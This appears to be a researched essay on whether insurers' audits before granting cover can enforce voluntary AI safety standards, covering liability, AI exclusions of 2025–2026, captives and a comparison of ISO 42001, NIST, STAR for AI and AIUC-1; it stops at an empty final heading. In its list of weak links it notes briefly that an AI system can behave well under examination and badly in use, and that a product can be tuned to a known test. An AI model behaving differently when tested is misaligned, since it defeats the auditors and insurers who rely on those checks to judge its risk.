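# How Insurers' Audits Before Coverage Can Enforce AI Safety Standards

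## What insurers, auditors and voluntary AI safety standards do

A voluntary AI safety standard is a published set of practices that a company may choose to follow when it builds or uses artificial intelligence. It covers matters such as which tests to run before a release, who can shut a system down, and how to protect customers' data. A pre-insurance audit is an examination of an applicant's systems and practices that an insurer carries out or requires before it grants cover. If an insurer will only cover companies that pass an audit against a safety standard, a company that wants the insurance has to meet the standard, even though no law makes it do so.

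The arrangement is meant to fix a problem with promises. An AI company can announce that it follows a safety standard and then cut the testing short when a competitor is about to release a product. Customers and the public see the announcement and the product, and very little of what happened in between. If the truth does come out, they often have no penalty to impose beyond taking their business elsewhere. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports the view of Rune Kvist, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI products, that developers are already retreating from voluntary safety commitments. There are commercial reasons to expect this. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to a race for a market in which the winner may take most of the revenue, and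 to safety research that one company pays for and its competitors benefit from. (Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but did the underlying research before joining.)

A government inspectorate with the power to fine could deal with both the secrecy and the lack of a penalty. An insurer could in principle do the same, because the company wants coverage and the insurer can ask questions before providing it.

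### How an insurance contract works

A company that buys insurance swaps a large, uncertain loss for a smaller, certain cost. The company, called the policyholder, pays a premium, usually every year, and in return the insurer promises to pay for specified kinds of loss. Liability insurance matters most here, because it pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, and often the lawyers' fees for contesting the claim.

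Three policy terms determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. The limit is the most it will pay. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the cover. For example, suppose a vendor of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, has a policy with a $10 million limit and a $250,000 deductible. If the agent leaks a client's records and a court awards the client $4 million, the vendor pays $250,000 and the insurer pays $3.75 million. If the court awards $14 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the vendor pays the other $4 million. If the policy excluded data leaks, the vendor would pay the full award in both cases. Trout reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, which leaves a gap for specialist insurers to fill.

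An insurer bases the premium on the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its likely size. It then adds its running costs, a profit, and the cost of the capital it must hold in reserve for bad years. Losses that vary widely from year to year require a bigger reserve, so a volatile risk costs more to insure than a steady one with the same average loss.

The company that sells a policy may not be the one that pays the claims. An insurer that does not want to bear all of a large loss passes part of it, with part of the premium, to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. A managing general agent selects and prices risks for insurers, which pay the claims, and typically earns a commission. The agent may know far more about a new technology than those insurers and have much less money at stake if it misjudges an applicant.

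### Why insurers care what policyholders do

An insurer that knows nothing about its applicants has two problems, which economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. The example below shows how both arise, using invented figures and leaving out running costs.

Suppose half the vendors applying for cover are careful and half are careless. A careful vendor has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000. A careless vendor has a 5% chance, so its expected loss is $500,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone the average, $300,000, to break even. Many careful vendors will decide that this is too much to cover an expected loss of $100,000 and go without. The careless ones will stay, because the price is well below their expected loss. The insurer then collects $300,000 from each careless vendor but pays out $500,000 on average,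 with fewer careful vendors to make up the difference. Adverse selection is this tendency of the riskiest applicants to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot identify them. If an audit can separate the two groups, the insurer can offer the careful vendors a price they will accept, and charge the careless ones the full $500,000 or turn them away.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care after buying insurance because someone else bears the loss. Say a careless vendor could spend $60,000 on better controls and cut its expected loss from $500,000 to $300,000. Without insurance, the spending pays for itself more than three times over. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the vendor pays the $60,000 and the insurer gets the $200,000 saving, so the vendor has no financial reason to install the controls. A deductible helps somewhat because it leaves part of each loss with the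 vendor. The insurer can also make the controls a condition of cover, or take more than $60,000 off the premium for a vendor that installs them. For either approach, the insurer must be able to check that the controls exist and work, since otherwise a vendor could take the discount without installing them.

Insurers have their own reasons to examine a company before covering it. Trout gives the example of cyber insurance, where underwriters (the people who decide whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms) assess an applicant's security at length before offering cover. Trout lists four tools that insurers use to influence behaviour: requiring a safety standard as a condition of cover, charging less for safer practices, auditing or monitoring policyholders, and refusing to pay claims when a policyholder has broken the contract. Insurers also have a sales motive for reducing risk,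 because it allows them to attract customers with lower premiums.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue developed the idea that this is a form of private regulation, before the AI industry took an interest in it. They argued that insurers, in trying to limit moral hazard, do much of what a government regulator does: they gather information about risky conduct, set rules for it, and reward or punish it through the price and terms of cover. On this view, insurance can make policyholders more careful than they would be uninsured, whereas the usual worry is that it makes them less careful.

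Trout argues that insurance helps only when companies would otherwise take too little care. Fire is the clearest example. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbors, but its owner doesn't benefit from that protection and so spends too little on brick. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that does not burn. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment as the city grew. Other scholars, including Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that liability insurers will do the same for AI.

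An insurer's interest in safety is limited roughly to the damage it is liable for. Preventing harm saves it money only when that reduces the claims it pays. It pays nothing for damage above the policy's limit, damage the policy excludes, or damage for which nobody can successfully sue.

### Standards, audits, certificates and policies

People who write about AI assurance tend to run together four things that different organisations usually supply.

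A standard is a document that lists, more or less precisely, what a company should do. It has no effect by itself. Government agencies, industry associations and specialist standards bodies write most standards. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

An audit is an investigation of whether a company meets a standard. Accounting firms, security consultancies and testing laboratories conduct audits, and some insurers employ their own inspectors. An audit of an AI product may include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. The auditor usually shares the findings only with the company.

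A certificate is a short public statement that the company passed the audit. Customers see the certificate but seldom see the findings behind it. Kvist compares AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with SOC 2, a security certification that young software companies show corporate buyers to prove they can be trusted with data.

A policy is the insurance contract, and only an insurer can issue one. A certificate describes a company on the day of the audit, whereas a policy commits the insurer to pay for covered losses afterwards. A certifier that passes a bad product may lose some reputation, but an insurer that covers one has to pay the claims. This is the main reason to involve an insurer, since certification can and does exist without insurance. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview by a law firm whose partner helped to write AIUC-1, Kvist observes that once an AI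 company offers to do a customer's work, "there's a question of who's going to take the responsibility", which a certificate does not settle.

Insurers have sometimes funded safety work without doing all of it themselves. Trout and colleagues recount that when electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which researched the risks, wrote standards and certified products. AIUC instead combines the standard, the audit and the insurance in one company, which raises questions about its independence.

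### The argument of July 2025

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025. Kvist had been the first product and sales hire at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One co-founder, Brandon Wang, had started a consumer underwriting business. The other, Rajiv Dattani, had led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey and then been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for developers. Goldman reports a first funding round of $15 million, led by the investor Nat Friedman, with the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the backers. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a post by a Sydney adviser that cites a podcast interview with Kvist, gives a figure of $40 million raised by September 2026 but does not make clear whether that is a new round or the total. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC's policies cover losses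 of up to $50 million and other insurers back them, so those insurers appear to be providing much or all of the capital at risk. Neely's post claims that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage, and a policy with a $50 million limit would leave three quarters of such a loss uncovered.

In the month of the launch, AIUC's three founders published an essay, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, which argues that insurers are well placed to enforce safety standards because they audit before they insure. In its account, business customers worry about what an AI product might do and want someone to answer for it, so the vendor looks for insurance. The insurer requires an examination of the product first, and the vendor, wanting the cover, shows it things that no customer or journalist would get to see. The insurer then uses what it has found to set a price, demand changes or decline. According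 to Insurance Journal (2025), the cost and availability of AIUC's cover depend directly on the audit results. An insurer of this kind could therefore see a company's practices and penalise bad ones, neither of which outsiders can do.

The founders sell the service they recommend, and that is a reason to look at each step separately. The claim is a chain of at least six links:

1. Refusal has to hurt. A vendor that loses contracts without insurance will put up with an audit. A company that can get cover elsewhere, or pay its losses from its own funds, can ignore the insurer.
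2. The standard has to be sound. If its requirements have little to do with what causes harm, a strict audit enforces the wrong things.
3. Access has to be real. An applicant that chooses which documents to hand over and which version of the product to demonstrate has told the insurer little more than it tells the public.
4. The test has to be valid. A system can behave well under examination and badly in use, and its developer may replace the underlying model a month later.
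5. The terms have to bind. Findings matter only if they change the price, the conditions or the decision to insure, and a condition that nobody checks after signature is another promise.
6. The auditor and the insurer have to stay strict. Auditors earn fees from the companies they examine, and a lenient insurer can take customers from a demanding one.

The founders and their allies have argued hardest for the first of these. Trout and colleagues write that vendors need insurance to win large contracts and need safeguards to get insurance. Their evidence is Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises, and smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could do the same. This is decent evidence that business customers want someone to take responsibility for an AI product,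 but it does not show an insurer turning a vendor down or a vendor becoming safer to be accepted. Neely goes further, asserting that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one", but that looks wrong for the largest companies. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they want, and both have kept releasing models.

The chances of failure at each link also compound. If each of the six links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). In practice, though, failures are often partial and can cause one another. For example, where few companies need the insurance, insurers compete harder for those that do and have more reason to be lenient with them.

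Trout argues that even an insurer unable to judge individual AI systems can set premiums by company size, scale of deployment and industry, as cyber insurers have done profitably. Premiums would then rise as a company did more risky business, which could slow the industry somewhat. But this pricing wouldn't enforce any safety standard, because a vendor that met every requirement would pay the same as a similar one that ignored them. An insurer that wants to reward the careful vendor would still have to audit it.

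## Checking that a refusal of cover would cost the AI company something

How much a refusal of cover hurts an AI company depends on its next best option. The company might go to a less demanding insurer, pay its own losses, rely on an older policy that happens to cover AI, or ignore losses too large for it ever to pay. If any of these is nearly as good for the company as the audited policy, it can give up the policy rather than meet the standard, even if the standard is sound and the auditor is skilled.

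### Liability, and companies that cannot pay

The most basic reason to buy liability insurance is the risk of losing in court. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites litigation data from Testudo, a firm that sells AI insurance. By Testudo's count, US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. The sums vary enormously: Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

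Developers push some of this risk onto their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer similar terms. A bank that paid $300,000 for the year and lost $10 million through a model's error could recover at most $300,000 under such a contract. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers promise to cover customers' losses. The cap does not stop an injured outsider, who never signed the contract, from suing the developer directly.

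Liability does less to deter a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot lose more than it owns, however much a court awards. For example, a start-up with $5 million in assets might run agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only 1% of $5 million, or $50,000, and others bear the rest. A safeguard that cost $200,000 a year and halved the chance of the accident would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year but save the start-up only $25,000, so the start-up would have no financial reason to install it.

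The start-up wouldn't buy insurance voluntarily either. A policy that paid the full $100 million would cost at least $1 million a year and remove an expected loss of only $50,000. But if the start-up had to buy the policy and the insurer could verify the safeguard, installing it would cut the premium by about $500,000 and easily pay for itself. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that judgment-proof companies therefore need to be legally required to insure, and cites studies of environmental damage that found the same problem and some improvement where the law required insurance.

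Trout assessed whether the frontier developers are judgment-proof by testing them against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company seems able to insure across all its policies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it, but smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their survival would have depended on investors putting in more money after a disaster. These assessments use finances from 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, and are out of date for any company that has grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. The $20 billion figure also reflects how much insurers can pay, not how much harm AI could do, and a trillion-dollar catastrophe would exceed the net assets of every company on the list.

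So liability alone gives an insurer little leverage over a company with almost no assets to lose, or over one rich enough to pay its own claims. It should give the most leverage over companies between these extremes, which have substantial assets that a single large court judgment could wipe out.

### Customers, financiers and the law

A small vendor probably has more to fear from losing customers than from being sued. CSIS says businesses routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant insurance, and Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want corporate clients. A judgment-proof start-up may well buy insurance to win contracts, even if it isn't worried about lawsuits.

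But the policies customers require are ordinary business policies, so a vendor can buy general liability insurance that excludes AI and still show proof of insurance. Unless the customer's purchasing department asks specifically about AI, the vendor meets the requirement without anyone examining its product.

Surveys suggest that demand for AI cover is widespread but may be shallow. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries in 2025. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. A willingness to pay 10% more is some way short of a willingness to submit to an audit and rebuild a product. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, place the demand mainly among technology vendors, companies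 with private equity or venture capital behind them, and the financial, legal and medical professions. (Three of the 37 authors, including the lead author, work at AIUC.)

Lenders and investors can impose the same requirement. Trout and colleagues point out that financiers will not lease aircraft to an airline that lacks adequate insurance, and that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their losses. An airline cannot fly without aircraft, so the lessor's demand is hard to evade. There is little evidence yet that financiers demand liability cover for AI models, and they have put enormous sums into frontier developers that cannot buy as much insurance as they want.

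A legal duty to insure is the strongest form of pressure. Oil tankers, for example, need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and CSIS recounts that Iran's exports plummeted as a result. Refusal worked because someone at the dock checked for insurance and turned away ships without it. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire now requires it too. None of the state AI laws that CSIS describes requires developers to buy insurance, although the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed compulsory cover for catastrophes.

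### Silent cover and the exclusions of 2026

Most companies that use AI already have some insurance for it through silent cover, which is cover for AI losses under an older policy that never mentions AI. If a company's chatbot gives a client advice that causes heavy losses, the company's professional liability policy may pay because nothing in the wording excludes it. Trout notes that courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

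Silent cover is a problem for enforcement because it offers an alternative to audited cover with no extra charge and no scrutiny. A company that believes its existing policy will pay has no reason to agree to an audit.

Insurers have begun to withdraw general liability cover for claims involving generative AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a private body that drafts the standard wording most US general liability insurers rely on, published a set of generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and "advertising injury" (which includes defamation) that arise out of generative AI. The second excludes only the advertising claims, and the third applies to work the policyholder has already completed.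 "Arising out of" is a broad phrase, so if a builder used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job, the exclusion might apply to a later claim about that job.

The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could then strip a defendant of its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported in October that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions.

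Insurers quickly got the exclusions through the state regulators who must review their policy wording. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding by the technology publication The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests for exclusions, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. By CSIS's count, over 60 insurance groups have filed for them, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine and W.R. Berkley. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

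These numbers are counts of permissions to exclude AI, not of policies that exclude it. The ISO wording is optional, so an insurer with an approved exclusion can add it to every policy, to some, or to none. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own exclusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026. By December, *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) described that silence as ending. Both can be right, since insurers usually change wording when a policy comes up for renewal. The renewals of early 2027 will show how many insurers use the permission. A second round of exclusions may follow, as ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting some specifically for AI agents.

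A Geneva Association table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a loss usually needs only one policy to pay for it. A privacy breach that a cyber policy covers is insured even if the other seven policies exclude it. The table does show that some AI losses aren't covered by any policy, and that a company with only one or two kinds of insurance could have large gaps.

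### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover names AI losses explicitly and prices them. It remains a small, specialist business:

| Seller | What it offers | Most it will pay per policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Cover for AI agents, conditional on certification against AIUC-1 | $50 million |
| Armilla | Cover for poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Munich Re | Payment if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level | Varies by contract |
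| Testudo | Cover for lawsuits against companies that use generative AI, since January 2026 | Within the $25–50 million ceiling CSIS gives for the market |
| CFC | AI cover written into seven existing types of policy, since June 2026 | Within the same ceiling |

Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher, or between $500 million and $5 billion. They believe limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing, an outcome AIUC would profit from.

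Some of this cover also excludes the buyers who need it most. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own models, so the addition doesn't help a firm that only uses ChatGPT. According to CSIS, the reason is that a company that controls its model can show the insurer how it trained and tested the model, which a company renting one usually can't do.

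### Whether exclusions send companies to an auditor

In the hopeful account, exclusions create the market for audited cover. A company loses its silent cover, notices the gap, and goes to a specialist insurer that will fill it after an examination. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects this "repurchase demand". Cyber insurance developed this way when insurers removed hacking losses from general policies and sold separate cover for them, although according to CSIS it took about twenty years to go from the first niche policies to a mainstream product.

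Several things can interrupt the sequence. One is that the company may not notice it has no cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said in November 2026 that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies, and *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) adds that many have lost their AI cover anyway. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most brokers' clients have not checked whether they are covered. Such a company has no AI insurance, has had no audit, and feels no pressure to change until somebody sues it.

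A company that does notice an AI exclusion may find little replacement cover to buy. Rosanes points out that separate cyber policies already existed when ISO excluded cyber losses, whereas no "admitted" product (one sold through the ordinary state-regulated market) replaces the cover that AI exclusions remove. The company may instead switch to one of the many insurers whose policies still don't mention AI. A replacement policy also may not involve much of an audit. If insurers restore AI cover to ordinary policies after only a short questionnaire, companies will regain it without an audit that could enforce safety standards.

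*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that insurers, rather than first excluding AI, keep covering it on condition that clients adopt a recognised system for managing its risks. This requirement would reach far more companies than the specialist market does, because it would apply to insurance they already buy.

CSIS calls the present situation regulation by withdrawal. It argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, because for most businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden. Insurers of cars and workplaces eventually offered cover in return for precautions, but most AI insurers have so far only taken cover away. CSIS thinks the root cause is that insurers cannot see how clients use AI and so cannot price the risk. Its report recommends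 remedies including a national database of AI incidents and government licences for independent bodies that verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the research.

The diagnosis of the insurers seems right, but the claim about prohibition looks too strong. Companies that don't know they have lost their cover aren't holding back from using AI because of it, and CSIS itself describes smaller businesses that use AI with no insurance for the consequences. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey go further, arguing that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, they note, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as the cyber market did. If they are right about existing policies, policyholders benefit, but insurance becomes less useful for enforcing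 standards, because a company whose old policy pays its AI claims can ignore the auditor.

### How the frontier developers insure themselves

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. CSIS says Anthropic is paying the settlement from its own balance sheet, while *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says only that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for it. Either way, the company has absorbed a loss thirty times the largest affirmative AI policy on sale and has since filed for a public share offering.

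*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, by Zeballos-Roig, reports that Anthropic addressed insurance in its October 2026 documents for that offering. The company warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic one. Companies list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning reveals little about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that Anthropic does not expect insurance to cover all its losses from one.

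The usual alternative is a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The parent company funds the captive and pays it premiums, and the captive pays the parent's claims. It often passes the largest losses to outside reinsurers. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for some cyber and platform liability since the 2010s, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored them. Captives are also growing fast as insurance for the physical risks of AI data centres, according to *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026).

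A captive insurer can make financial sense, but it is poorly placed to enforce safety standards. Its managers answer to the company they would have to refuse, and any loss it pays still comes out of the same group's funds. A reinsurer backing the captive could insist on its own audit, which would keep some outside pressure on the company. Trout would not let companies use captives with no outside capital to meet any future legal duty to insure.

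Even a developer that wanted outside insurance might not improve its safety practices to pass an audit, because a threat to refuse cover works only if passing would secure it. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says the insurance industry lacks the capacity to insure frontier developers, because one mistake in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. If an insurer can offer $300 million of cover to a company facing claims in the billions, better safety practices gain the company very little extra protection.

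### Working out what a refusal would cost

An analyst can judge whether an insurer has any influence over a particular company by listing what the company would lose if it were refused cover, then removing anything it could keep by other means. The analyst can then compare the remaining losses with the cost of passing the audit.

| | Start-up selling agents to banks | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
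| Customers | Loses any bank that insists on AI-specific cover | Loses few, since customers have a handful of suppliers to choose from |
| Payment of claims | Matters little if the start-up is judgment-proof | Loses perhaps a few hundred million dollars of protection |
| Finance | May trouble investors who expect cover | Investors have backed developers despite gaps in cover |
| Legal permission | No general duty to insure AI | No general duty to insure AI |
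| Substitutes | A less demanding insurer, or a policy that doesn't mention AI | A captive, or its own funds |

Suppose that three of the five client banks of the earlier start-up, which has $5 million in assets, demand AI-specific cover, and that their contracts bring in $2 million a year in profit. Passing the audit would cost $400,000 and the policy another $250,000. The start-up would pay the $650,000, because being refused cover would cost it about three times as much. But if the banks would accept a $350,000 policy from an insurer that does no audit, the start-up could save $300,000 by buying that one, and the first insurer's standard would have no effect on it. The standard would also have no effect if the banks asked only for general liability insurance. Whether the audit matters therefore depends on the wording of the banks' contracts, which makes them the most useful single document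 to check.

For a frontier developer, by contrast, losing $300 million of cover would cost less than a long delay to a major model. Insurers may have more leverage through directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims that shareholders and others bring against a company's leaders personally. Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for it are rising. Experienced outsiders are often reluctant to join a public company's board without this protection, so a developer might take safety questions more seriously from an insurer deciding whether to provide it than from one offering to cover its models.

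## Choosing the standard to audit against

An insurer whose refusal would hurt a company still has to decide what to require for coverage. It could write its own requirements, but using a published standard is cheaper and lets it compare applicants.

### Requirements an auditor can check

An auditor can enforce a requirement only if the evidence can clearly show whether the company met it. If the requirement is "Have an outside firm test the chatbot for false answers every three months," the company either has a test report for each quarter or doesn't. But if the requirement is "Take appropriate steps to keep the chatbot accurate," two competent auditors could examine the same chatbot and disagree, and a company accused of breaking the rule could always argue that its steps were appropriate.

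How much it means to meet a requirement depends on what the requirement covers. Management requirements call for a policy, a responsible manager or a documented procedure. Safeguard requirements prescribe a specific protection, such as a filter on the chatbot's answers. Performance requirements set a score that the product has to reach in a test. Trout and colleagues illustrate the difference between safeguards and performance with the difference between asking whether a car has brakes and asking whether it stops within a given distance. A management requirement for the same car might be that the manufacturer keeps a written procedure for designing brakes.

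Suppose a bank's chatbot generates false answers to nine in every hundred questions, and a filter catches a third of them, so customers still get six. The bank also has a written testing policy and a manager in charge of it. The bank passes the management and safeguard requirements, but it would fail a performance requirement of no more than two false answers per hundred questions. An insurer that pays for the consequences of false answers cares mostly about how many reach customers.

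Performance requirements have drawbacks of their own. Someone has to choose the questions and defend the threshold, and a developer can tune its product to a test it has already seen. A single score also hides how serious each error is, since one false answer about a wire transfer can cost more than fifty about opening hours. Safeguards are easier to inspect, and they may be all an auditor can check when an accident is too rare to show up in a test. Management requirements need the least revision and fit almost any company, because they specify so little about the product.

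### Four standards compared

Trout and colleagues identify four standards that an insurer of AI agents might use: ISO 42001, STAR for AI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AIUC-1. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office that drafted the AI exclusions. STAR for AI is an assurance programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, and uses a list of security measures called the AI Controls Matrix.

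| Standard | Issuer | Scope | Revision cycle | Can a company be certified? | Performance thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (2023) | Private international standards body | How an organisation manages any machine learning system | Probably about five years | Yes | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | US federal agency | Risks of any machine learning system, with a supplement on generative AI | Several years; a revision is under way | No | No |
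| STAR for AI (2025) | Industry non-profit | Mainly the security of AI services and their cloud suppliers | No fixed cycle known; the controls changed in July 2026 | Yes, at its higher level | No |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Start-up that also sells the insurance | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents in business use | Quarterly | Yes, for 12 months | Yes, according to Trout and colleagues |

Most of this comparison comes from a paper whose authors include AIUC staff. They acknowledge this conflict of interest and say they relied on each standard's published text. They also list AIUC-1's disadvantages, describing it as rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

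An insurer that accepts "STAR for AI" certification without naming the level may be accepting the applicant's own word. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a first level at which the company fills in a questionnaire about itself, with no outside audit. Companies can earn an extra badge by having software check their answers. The second level involves independent assessment, and the Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) explains that companies can reach it with an existing certificate under ISO 42001 or ISO 27001, an older standard for information security.

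The standards overlap, and companies are often certified against several. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, told customers in August 2026 that it held AIUC-1, ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 certificates, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the Cloud Security Alliance's 247 controls with the other standards. ISO 42001 fully matches 59% of the controls, AIUC-1 28% and the NIST documents 7%. These figures measure shared subject matter, not how much proof each standard requires. ISO 42001 scores well even though it contains almost no technical instructions.

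AIUC-1's low figure is mostly deliberate. It had no counterpart at all for 104 of the controls, and Bregkou attributes 97 of those gaps to ordinary matters such as building security, staff laptops and backups, which AIUC-1 leaves to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An insurer that covers data leaks has to worry about these matters too, so AIUC-1 alone is not enough. In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, launched an assurance offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI agents.

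US insurers have another reason to pick a standard that fits NIST's framework. Trout and colleagues observe that American courts rarely cite ISO 27001 when deciding what counts as reasonable cybersecurity and usually turn to NIST's guidance, which is free and comes from a government body. They expect courts to do the same for AI.

These standards suit companies that build products on somebody else's model. AIUC-1 has no controls for the model's developer. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does address model developers, but Trout and colleagues set it aside because their subject is agents. An insurer of a frontier developer would need a different standard.

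### One false answer under each standard

Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy, makes a useful test case. Engineers call a confident false statement of this kind a hallucination.

ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. Its nearest control, 6.2.4, requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI system. An airline could satisfy an auditor with a careful test plan that never tests the chatbot on refunds.

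NIST's supplement on generative AI does include the problem, which it calls "confabulation". One action it recommends is comparing the system's output with known facts, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Assess the accuracy, quality, reliability, and authenticity of GAI output*. An airline that included its refund rules among those facts could well have caught the error. But the action is only advice. It sets no acceptable error rate, and no auditor certifies that a company has followed it. An insurer could still make it a condition of cover by setting an acceptable error rate itself.

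The AI Controls Matrix has a control on checking outputs (AIS-09) that is broad enough to cover false statements but doesn't prescribe a particular remedy. At the first level of STAR for AI, the airline itself would report whether it met the control.

AIUC-1 is the most specific standard. Its requirement D001 prescribes safeguards such as citations that users can see and a groundedness filter, software that checks each answer against trusted documents before the customer receives it. In this case, the filter would have compared the chatbot's promise with the airline's real refund rules. Prediction Guard, a company that sells such filters, quotes AIUC-1 as accepting "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" as evidence of this safeguard. An auditor can check for that evidence with a yes or no, but the check only confirms that the filter exists and doesn't test how well it works.

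Requirement D002 comes closer to measuring performance. Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires the vendor to have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months. The report must include the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for fixing problems. The requirement sets no limit on false answers, although Trout and colleagues write that certification depends on reaching benchmarks in standardised tests. AIUC may keep the pass marks in its testing programme instead of the published requirement. If so, customers and other insurers cannot tell from the requirement whether a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would pass, and an insurer relying on the certificate should ask AIUC for the pass mark.

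### What AIUC-1 requires

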